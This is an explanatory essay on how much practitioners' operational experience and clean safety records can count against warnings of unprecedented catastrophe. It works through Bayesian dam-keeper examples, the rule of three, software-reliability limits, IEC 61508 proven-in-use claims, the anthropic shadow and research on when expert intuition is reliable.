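# How expert operational experience should weigh on claims of unprecedented catastrophe

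## What can working experience tell us about a disaster that has never happened?

Operational experience is what people learn by running, defending, repairing or commanding a system in real use, together with the records of how the system performed. Practitioners are people whose expertise comes mainly from this experience, such as reactor operators, launch engineers, network administrators and military officers. They sometimes hear warnings of an unprecedented risk, meaning the possibility of a kind of event that has never occurred and whose frequency therefore can't be measured. Nuclear strategists, spaceflight engineers, reactor regulators, physicists and biologists have all had to decide how much working experience should count against such warnings, and people who work on artificial intelligence now face the same decision.

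Working experience can provide several kinds of evidence about a disaster that has never happened, some of it strong. Practitioners often lump these together when they respond to a warning: "I have worked on these systems for twenty years and have never seen this, so it is improbable." Those who gave the warning tend to reply that we learn very little about an event from twenty years without it, which is a fair response to only one of these kinds of evidence.

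### Four kinds of evidence in one sentence

A lift mechanic who tells a nervous tenant that the car will not fall may mean that she has looked after forty lifts for twenty years and none has fallen. That record covers 800 lift-years of exposure, which is the amount of time, use or trials in which the event could have happened.

She may instead be thinking of the lift's construction. Several steel ropes hold the car, and if it runs too fast, a governor trips a set of jaws that grip the guide rails. She could have had most of this knowledge of mechanisms and barriers on her first day at work, though the twenty years have taught her which jaws rust. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (September 2026), the computer scientists who doubt that AI agents could seize the internet argue mostly in this way, citing the variety of its equipment and the scarcity of advanced chips.

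Her logbook may also record near misses, which could have ended in disaster but did not, and precursors, which complete part of a known path to an accident. A badly frayed rope that she caught at inspection is a precursor. A mechanic who has "never seen a lift fall" could have ten such entries in her log or none.

Or she may stand in the motor room, listen, and feel sure that the machine is in good condition without being able to say how she knows. Psychologists who study this kind of trained intuition say its reliability depends on regular feedback, and nobody can have had feedback from a disaster that has never happened.

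An elevator mechanic who says "I've never seen it" when a tenant asks about a falling car may be relying on a count of cases without a fall, knowledge of the safeguards, or a clean logbook. The tenant needs to know which, because each can mislead in a different way. The count may be too small to include an event as rare as a fall. The safeguards may not prevent a kind of fall that nobody has thought of. The logbook may be clean only because nobody recorded incidents.

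### The dam keeper

Suppose a keeper has watched a dam for twenty years and has never seen a flood pour over the top. Suppose also that the valley is either dangerous, with a 2% chance of such a flood in any year, or safe, with a one in 10,000 chance. Before anyone consults the keeper, engineers study the rainfall and estimate a 10% probability that the valley is dangerous. This 10% is the prior, the probability assigned to a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence.

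If the valley is dangerous, the probability of twenty years without a flood is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 67%. If it is safe, the probability is 99.8%. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here it is 99.8% divided by 67%, or about 1.5. The odds that the valley is safe began at nine to one. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives about 13.5 to one, so twenty years without a flood lower the probability that the valley is dangerous from 10% to 7%.

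If the dangerous valley instead flooded one year in five, the probability of twenty dry years there would drop to about 1.2%, the likelihood ratio would rise to about 87, and the 10% would shrink to roughly one in 780. The same work by the keeper therefore provides nearly decisive evidence against a frequent danger but only weak evidence against a rare one.

To weigh a practitioner's experience as evidence about a danger, we can compare how probable that experience would be if the danger were real with how probable it would be if it were not. If the two probabilities are close, the experience is weak evidence, however long it took to gather.

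The keeper's gauge book may be stronger evidence than his count of years. Suppose that, over twenty years without an overflow, a keeper in the dangerous valley (the one with the 2% risk) has a 50% chance of seeing the water come within a hand's breadth of the crest at least once, and a keeper in the safe valley has a 5% chance. If he did see it, the estimate of danger rises from 7% to about 43%, even though he has never seen a flood. If he read the gauge every day and the water never came that close, the estimate falls to just under 4%. A keeper who had no gauge and didn't watch the water during storms can't make either adjustment.

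### Which past cases to count

The engineers might have based the 10% on floods at all the dams in the country, at earth dams of the same age, or at dams on the same river. Each of these is a reference class, a group of past cases from which to estimate a probability, and each could give a different figure. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this problem arise on all the leading accounts of probability, including the one that defines it as a frequency and the one that treats it as a degree of belief. An expert who calls the number a personal judgement still faces this problem.

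Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle that Cohen devised in 1977 and Bolinger reworked in 2020. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Of ten boy scouts present, nine paid; of three Canadians, two paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout, the only one there. Did he pay? Judged as an attender, he has a 99% chance of having sneaked in. Judged as a scout he has a 10% chance, and as a Canadian 33%. (Read strictly, the head-counts give him away: nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers where only ten people paid, so the one man in both groups must have paid. If the percentages are estimates from samples, the difficulty comes back.)

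The difficulty is smaller for anyone who makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two statistical models that forecast which patients will need readmission. Suppose that for a thousand patients one model puts the chance at about 30% and the other at about 10%. The hospital can count how many of the thousand return and correct whichever model was wrong. Two models therefore cannot both keep fitting the evidence while disagreeing widely about many patients, because the hospital can check them against the outcomes for those patients. A single forecast about a single case cannot be checked this way, because there is no group of outcomes to count.

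Practitioners often make many similar predictions at work, such as which pumps will fail this winter or which alarms are false. They can learn from the results and become well calibrated, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. An unprecedented catastrophe is a single case. Good calibration on pumps is a reason to listen to someone about pumps, but it carries over to the catastrophe only if the catastrophe would come about in the ways that pumps fail.

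### Three meanings of "no precedent"

A disaster that has never happened can consist of events that have each happened separately. Suppose a dam keeper has seen a record storm, has seen driftwood jam the spillway, and has been away ill on a night when someone should have opened the gates. He can estimate from experience how often each of these happens, but not how likely they are to happen together. If the storm comes one year in twenty, the spillway is jammed one night in ten, he is absent one night in fifty, and these events are independent, the chance that all three coincide in a given year is one in 10,000. But storms carry driftwood and wash out the road to the dam. If a great storm jams the spillway half the time and keeps him away one time in five, the chance is one in 200.

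In other cases the system itself is new. If the water company replaces the old wall with a thinner one of a design that nobody has used, the count of flood-free years goes back to zero. Knowledge of mechanisms carries over better, because water still erodes earth in the same way. Even so, Thomas (2024) remarks in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is not much to go on when a catastrophe would be of a novel kind. The twenty years of experience now come from a different dam, and the dispute may be about how similar the two dams are.

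Lastly, some disasters would leave nobody to report them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) pointed out that estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars are based on how often these events have happened. They argued that such estimates systematically understate the risk of any catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing. Thomas argues that the historical record has no such bias.

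The dam example makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose the keeper lives directly below the dam, so that a flood would have killed him. Anyone who finds him alive will hear about twenty years without a flood, whichever valley he lives in. On one view, his report was therefore certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is one and the record is no evidence of which valley he lives in. On the other view, his survival counts as evidence because it had a probability of 67% in the dangerous valley and 99.8% in the safe one, so the record keeps the modest weight it had before. The second view seems right for the keeper, because a friend in the next town could have written down both percentages twenty years ago and then checked whether the cottage was still standing. The case is harder for life on Earth as a whole, because there is no outside observer who could do the same.

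Most of the disasters that practitioners argue about would leave plenty of witnesses, and for those, ordinary survivorship bias is the bigger worry. Motorcyclists killed in crashes can't report them, so the remedy is to count all motorcyclists, including those who died.

### The expert's word and the expert's evidence

A minister or a newspaper reader doesn't have the keeper's twenty years of experience, only his statement that a flood is improbable. The double question applies to that statement too, so they can ask how likely he would be to make it if the valley were dangerous. If he is relying only on his years without a flood, he would very likely still make it.

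Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses how a layperson can choose between specialists who disagree. In one example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Goldman compares the listener to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness had the "opportunity and ability to see" it. A layperson who understands nothing about dams can likewise ask how many dams an expert has watched, for how long, and whether he would have heard about a near miss at a neighbouring dam.

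Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of competence such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, and his examples favour practitioners. A layperson cannot say how to fix a broken air-conditioning system, but can watch a repairer fix it and see that cold air returns. Since countless answers would have been wrong, a repairer who is repeatedly right is not guessing.

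That argument fails when a practitioner dismisses an unprecedented disaster. Whether the disaster will happen this year has only two possible answers, and for a rare event, almost anyone who answers "no" will be right almost every year. A long run of correct predictions therefore does little to distinguish an expert who understands the danger from one who has never thought about it. The repair record is good evidence only of skill at repairs.

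Other experts' agreement may not be independent evidence. Goldman assesses this with a "likelihood quotient", the likelihood ratio from the dam example with an expert's belief as the observation. If one expert already holds a view, a second expert's agreement adds something only if the second is more likely to agree when the view is true than when it is false. By this principle, a guru's followers add nothing, however many there are. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

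When experts report experience, asking whose experience it is can often settle how much their agreement should count. Suppose ten keepers agree after sharing the shifts at one dam over the same twenty dry years. Together they provide a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as one keeper would. If the ten who agree had instead worked in separate valleys, either all dangerous or all safe, where floods strike independently, their 200 dry years would yield a ratio of about 56.

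Experts can also have a financial reason to play down a danger, if they make their living from the system in question, or to play it up, if their grants depend on the warning. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He adds that a whole field can lean one way to protect its funding, and that outsiders will have trouble noticing.

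*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that Goldman's project can succeed and recommends abandoning the problem. It distinguishes two routes for the layperson, judging the issue and judging the experts, and treats the first as extremely unpromising because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Asking what an expert was in a position to observe is a smaller task than either. It will seldom show who is right, but it can show that a confident opinion has almost no basis.

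American federal courts follow a similar rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) notes that a judge need not make these findings unless the other side objects. Experience alone can be enough. The committee notes to the rule mention a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart and a police agent who knows from experience what drug dealers' code words mean. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how it applies to the facts, because "taking the expert's word for it" is not enough. Since 2023 the rule has also placed more emphasis on keeping an opinion within what its basis can support.

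The dam keeper could meet that standard on many points. He could tell a court how high the water rose each winter, how he measured it, and how long the gates take to open. To claim that no flood will ever top the wall, he would need evidence beyond his twenty years of experience, such as a comparison of the spillway's capacity with the largest storm possible in the valley.

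## How much can a long record without disaster show?

The dam keeper's twenty years without a flood put an easily calculated limit on how frequent floods are likely to be, but they can't rule one out.

Suppose that an event has the same probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent. A trial could be a year, a flight or one run of a program. The probability of n trials in a row without the event is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without the event is very unlikely. Statisticians conventionally set the upper bound on p at the value that gives such a run a probability of 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3. The 95% upper bound on p after n trials without the event is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the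 bound is about 4.6/n, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

The keeper's bound is 3/20, or 15% a year. (The exact figure is 13.9%, because the approximation is rough for so few trials.) For the lift mechanic with 800 lift-years, the bound is 3/800, or one fall in 267 lift-years. At that rate, one of her forty lifts would fall about every seven years. That is far more often than anyone believes lifts fall, but her record alone can't exclude it at the usual standard. Her confidence that lifts are much safer has to come from what she knows about the ropes and the governor, or from other mechanics' records.

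The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. People often misread it as an estimate of the rate, but a clean record is compatible with every rate below the bound, including zero. They also misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies below 3/n, but assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior.

### Laplace's rule of succession

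In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. He began with a prior on which an event's probability, p, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After n trials without the event, the probability density of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the mean of p, 1/(n + 2), is the probability of the event on the next trial. Twenty years without a flood give a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, for a flood next year, and eighty would give 1/82, or 1.2%.

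A prior that treats all values alike still builds in an assumption about how likely a flood is, and that assumption depends on the unit of time. Before any data, the prior implies a 50% chance of a flood in the first year if the keeper treats all yearly probabilities alike, and 92% if the keeper does the same with monthly probabilities. After twenty years without a flood, the yearly and monthly priors give nearly the same chance for the next year, 4.5% and 4.7% respectively.

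Data shift a strong prior less easily. Suppose an engineer knows enough about the dam to start where Laplace's rule would have left her after 998 dry years, with a risk of one in 1,000. Eighty more dry years lower her estimate to one in 1,080. Someone who began with Laplace's prior and saw the same eighty years would estimate one in 82. These estimates differ by a factor of thirteen only because the two people started with different beliefs, so they should argue about the engineer's reasons for hers rather than about the eighty years.

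### Eighty quiet years

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly eighty years. Suppose one person puts the annual risk of some catastrophe that has not happened in that time at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of eighty years without the catastrophe is 0.99^80, or 0.45, if the risk is 1%, and 0.999^80, or 0.92, if it is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 0.92/0.45, so the record favours the lower estimate by only about two to one.

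Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now think the lower one is 67% likely, which reduces her average estimate of the annual risk from 0.55% to 0.39%. Someone who was 90% sure of the higher figure should still be 81% sure of it. The same calculation for other rates shows where the record is strong evidence.

| Annual risk | Probability of 80 quiet years | Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% |
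|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 | 4,200 |
| 5% | 0.017 | 56 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Eighty years without a catastrophe all but rule out an annual risk of 10% and count heavily against 5%. They barely separate 1% from 0.1%, and do even less to separate 0.1% from 0.01%. The difference between 1% and 0.1% matters greatly for policy. Over the next eighty years, an annual risk of 1% adds up to a 55% chance of catastrophe, and a risk of 0.1% to about 8%. The record would have to run for about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one.

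### Software that has never failed

Software engineers worked through this problem in detail in the early 1990s, as computers took over the flight controls of airliners. The most often quoted requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion operating hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years of flying.

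In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used a prior similar in spirit to Laplace's and found that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) probability of surviving a further t hours. A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An even chance of lasting another billion hours would require a billion hours of observation without failure, or about 114,000 years.

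They admitted that a prior assuming so little knowledge is unrealistic, since engineers do know something about how they built a program. So they asked what an engineer must have believed before a 1,000-hour test to end up giving the program an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that meets this condition, she had to start with a 46% probability of a million failure-free hours, and under another, 50%. Almost all of her final confidence was therefore there before the test.

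Littlewood and Strigini looked for a source of that confidence. Bridge engineers can over-design, because a structure that survives a heavy load will survive a lighter one. Software has no such continuity, and one odd combination of inputs can make a program fail after it has handled millions of others. A firm's past successes help a little. If its last five products all met the requirement, Laplace's rule still gives a one in seven chance that the next will not, even on the generous assumption that the products are alike. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first and leave the rare ones to be found. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the mean time between failures rose less than fourfold.

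In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see a rare failure. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years. For a system that fails once in a billion hours, the waits are a tenth as long. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running on 10,000 machines.

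Redundancy can shorten the test only if the redundant versions of a program fail independently. If three teams write the program separately and the computers take a majority vote, the system fails only when two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that is feasible to test, independent failures will coincide about once in several billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that if the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely not reveal any. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Knight and Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently.

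Speeding up the trials is more promising, because the number of trials matters more than the number of years. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a day would need about sixteen months of testing, while one that receives ten a second would need over a million years. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is faithful and whether it would detect a wrong answer. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, as some readers had believed, and thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system.

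Operating experience has an advantage over testing when many copies of a system are in use, because a large fleet can collect more hours of operation in a year than any laboratory could. But the public bears the risk while those hours accumulate.

### Starting from a partial prior

Because so much depends on the prior, and few people can defend a complete one, some reliability researchers ask the assessor to state only part of it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states one or two beliefs she can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots whose catastrophic failures should be so rare that testers will never observe one. It treats 90% confidence that the probability of a failure is below 0.001 as one defensible belief.

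Suppose again that she is 90% confident that the annual risk of catastrophe is at most 0.1%, and has no opinion about the rest. Eighty quiet years raise her confidence that the risk is below 1% from 90% to 95% in the worst case, where her 90% sits at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. This is because eighty quiet years are about twice as likely at the lower risk. But they may not make her any surer that the risk is at most 0.1%. In the worst case for that claim, the other 10% sits just above 0.1%, so quiet years are no evidence either way and her confidence stays at 90% however long the record is.

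The result changes if she has reason to think that the failure cannot happen. Suppose she is 90% confident that a program contains no fault, and again assumes nothing about the remaining 10%. After any number of clean runs, she can be at least 97% confident that the same number again will be clean. If she is only 50% confident that the program has no fault, the figure is 83%. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that good development practice is evidence of this kind, since its goal is to leave no faults rather than to reach a particular failure rate. A clean record supports a much stronger forecast when it comes with a sound argument that some mechanism rules the failure out. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation for families of such partial beliefs.

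### "Proven in use"

Many devices in factories and power stations have worked for years but were not built to a safety standard. Engineers can claim that such a device is "proven in use" under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when a vessel overheats. The standard ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. At SIL 2, a function that runs continuously may fail dangerously at a rate between once in a million hours and once in ten million hours.

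*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a commentary from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains where the required hours come from. For SIL 2, the standard calls for 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%. The 95% figure applies the rule of three to the stricter end of the SIL 2 range, one failure per ten million hours, and the 99% figure uses a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 3. One device would need 3,400 years to collect 30 million hours, while ten thousand devices would need about four months. The equivalent rule for cars, in ISO 26262, accepts 70% confidence and so requires only 12 million hours.

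A proven-in-use claim needs more than operating hours. The minimum evidence in the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) includes a formal system that records failures and separates dangerous ones from safe ones, proof that someone reviews those records regularly, a firmware version history, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old. For existing software, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) provides for the claim only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. The part of the standard that contains the table is being revised to add explanations and examples. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* records that voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of the standard.

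Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, described an assignment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. A company wanted to put its software into new American reactors on the ground that it had run for four or five decades without a failure. If that record is fifty years at one installation, the rule of three allows a failure rate as high as one every seventeen years. If a hundred installations each ran for fifty years, the limit is one failure per installation every 1,700 years. "Decades without failure" could describe either case, so a regulator would need to know how many copies there were, how they were used, and who would have noticed a failure.

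### What breaks the inference

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) warned engineers that they generally can't just "put in the numbers" and read off a safety level, because the formula assumes that the software will receive exactly the same mix of inputs in the future as in the past. Some programs have a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which they stop doing their critical job. That combination may never have occurred in the operating history. If it occurs now and then in the new application, the software will fail now and then, however many millions of hours it has run without failure.

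A repair also changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence from before the repair. They have to watch the repaired version run for a long time. By this standard, a practitioner whose system is updated every month has about a month of experience with the current version, plus whatever she can argue from its similarity to earlier versions.

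The formula also applies only if the trials are independent, and a long record may only repeat the same trial. Ladkin and Littlewood described software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Every hour of operation with a GPS signal had repeated the same condition, so no number of such hours could have exposed the fault.

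When runs depend on one another, a clean record can even be evidence that a system is less reliable. Suppose one hypothesis is that each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The other is that the first run had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and every later run repeats its result. A thousand clean runs have a probability of 37% on the first hypothesis and 99% on the second, so they favour the second hypothesis, under which the system is ten times likelier to fail when conditions change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches the same result more generally. If an assessor allows for dependence and has only weak evidence of reliability, failure-free runs can eventually lower the confidence she may conservatively hold.

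Incomplete reporting loosens the bound. If operators record only a fraction r of failures, a record with none in it limits the failure rate to 3/(rn) instead of 3/n. If they record one failure in five, 30 million hours without a recorded failure support a limit of one failure per two million hours, not one per ten million. Analog Devices lists several reasons to expect gaps in the record. Users tolerate software glitches and restart the machine, a backup hides the failure of the main unit, and devices the maker counts as running may be in storage.

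Finally, a record can be accurate about how often disasters happen and still mislead about how much harm to expect. For example, if the chance that a river's flood damage in a given year exceeds £x million is 1/x, up to a maximum of £10 billion when the whole valley is lost, the expected damage is about £10 million a year. In half of all eighty-year records, the worst flood costs no more than £115 million, yet larger floods account for more than half of the expected damage. Such losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous cases make up much of the total. A keeper who averages the damage in his own record will usually underestimate the expected damage, even if he has made no mistake and the river has not changed.

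### Certifying AI by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose applying this style of proof to artificial intelligence. They note that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but do not specify an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate will cover. A testing program called RoMA then runs the system on random variations of typical inputs and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate, without examining the system's internal workings. Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and may fail at most once in a billion hours.

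The scheme avoids some of the faults of an operating record. The tester draws the inputs at random from a stated range, so she knows what the trials were and that they were independent. But the number of trials is still a problem. If one misread image counts as a failure and the camera takes ten a second, the limit is one error in 36 trillion images. Under the 99% version of the rule of three, the tester would need about 166 trillion images without an error. Levy and Perl instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true average, which requires even more samples. Establishing even a much looser limit of one error in a billion images would take about two billion billion samples.

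RoMA needs far fewer tests because it doesn't have to observe failures. It measures how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each image, fits a normal curve to those scores, and estimates the probability of failure from the tail of the curve. This is an extrapolation from near misses. Levy and Perl report good agreement where the estimate could be checked. In a test on text with random typing errors, RoMA's estimate was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. As Butler and Finelli said of software models, an accurate fit at moderate reliability is little reason to trust the same curve at extreme reliability.

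Levy and Perl say the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the stated range, and that it lapses when the developer makes a material change to the system. Within those limits, it could be useful for a braking system, where everyone knows what failure looks like. But to sample for an unprecedented catastrophe, someone would first have to describe the inputs that lead to it.

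### Records that need a survivor

A numerical example shows how the anthropic shadow, the bias that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, would work. Suppose that over some past period a giant asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting a planet like ours, and that intelligent life exists today on every planet that escaped but on only 10% of those that were hit. Out of a hundred such planets, we would expect observers on the fifty that escaped and on five that were hit. Only five of these fifty-five planets, or about 9%, would have a crater to find. Observers who estimated the risk from how often planets with observers had been hit would therefore put it at about 9% instead of 50%.

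Thomas and others who deny the bias can accept this arithmetic but object to the conclusion, on the grounds that the observers have not counted their own existence as evidence. Suppose the observers are comparing a 50% risk with a 5% risk. The probability that they exist and have a clean record is 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 in favour of the lower risk. If they take their existence for granted and count only the clean record, the probabilities are 91% and 99.5%. The ratio then falls to 1.09, so almost the whole effect of the shadow comes from leaving their existence out of the evidence.

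A dam keeper who lived below his dam could count his survival as evidence that it was safe. His case differs from humanity's because he was already alive when the danger arose, whereas an earlier asteroid impact could have prevented humans from ever existing. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difference matters.

Taking observers' existence for granted matters far less for disasters that leave plenty of witnesses. If observers had a 90% chance of existing after the event instead of 10%, it would lower the likelihood ratio only from 1.9 to 1.8. Where the anthropic shadow could matter, as with giant impacts, we sometimes have a record that didn't depend on anyone's survival. The Moon has been exposed to the same population of asteroids as the Earth, and its craters can still be counted.

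## When can experts' trained judgement be trusted about rare events?

Practitioners often reject a warning without counting how many years have passed without a catastrophe. A lift mechanic who listens in the motor room and feels sure that the machine is sound is using tacit knowledge, a skill gained by practice that written instructions don't fully convey. Such judgements can be very accurate or worthless, and the people who make them usually can't tell which.

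### Firefighters and forecasters

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), began with opposing views of expert judgement and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, expecting them to choose between two plans, but they usually considered only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire he was facing, thought of a suitable action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if he foresaw trouble. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew the men and could predict how each would do, and he kept feeling this even after the training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

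Kahneman and Klein explain why expert intuition is reliable in some fields and not in others by treating it as recognition, an idea they take from Herbert Simon. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. Recognition can work only if the situation contains cues that reliably accompany the outcome and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings usually give some sign before they collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether he read the signs correctly.

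Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and listed the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and new nurses now learn from it.

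Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the task. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could know. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

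An expert can meet the conditions for some tasks but not for others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Auditors who are good with unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Their example closest to an unprecedented risk is a crew sent to a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. The firefighters may have decades of experience, but none of it is with a building in that state.

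An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement can be trusted on a particular question. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters, engineers and others who get clear feedback and face consequences for their mistakes tend to decline questions outside their field. A structural engineer who refers a question about an unfamiliar material to someone who works with it shows more awareness of their limits than one who answers confidently.

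### Learning from a disaster that has not happened

The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided the settings in which people learn into "kind" and "wicked" ones. According to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind setting, and absent or biased in a wicked one. A meteorologist works in a kind setting, because she can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. His hunches kept coming true because he checked each one by feeling the patient's tongue and spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

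A disaster that has never happened is a wicked setting for learning because nobody has had feedback on the event itself, and the feedback on precautions is biased. A dam will almost certainly still be standing next week whether or not its keeper inspects it, but the inspection takes up his morning. Over twenty years, hundreds of such experiences can teach him that inspections are a waste of time, even though all of them come from years without a flood.

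He still gets feedback on the separate steps towards a flood, such as storms and jammed spillways. Practitioners can also create feedback on purpose. A lift mechanic can trip the governor during an inspection and watch the jaws grip the rails, so she knows something about how the lift would behave in an emergency she has never seen.

It therefore helps to split an expert's judgement into steps and ask which of them the expert has seen. Suppose the keeper puts the chance of water coming over the wall at one in 200 a year, and his experience of storms, driftwood and gates makes this a good estimate. The valley floods disastrously only if the wall then gives way. He has never seen water go over it, so he has had no training in judging that step. The yearly risk of disaster is one in 2,000 if the chance of collapse is 10%, and about one in 220 if it is 90%. The keeper's skill can't narrow that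 ninefold range, though an engineer who has studied overtopped dams elsewhere might.

### Why rare events get too little weight

People who learn about a rare event from experience tend to act as if it were rarer than it is, even when it happens from time to time. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) showed this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a study of 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half of them read descriptions of pairs of lotteries, which listed all the prizes and probabilities, and chose one lottery from each pair. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press drew one outcome from a hidden lottery. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which lottery to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each student saw three of the six pairs.

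| First option | Second option | Chose first, from description | Chose first, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
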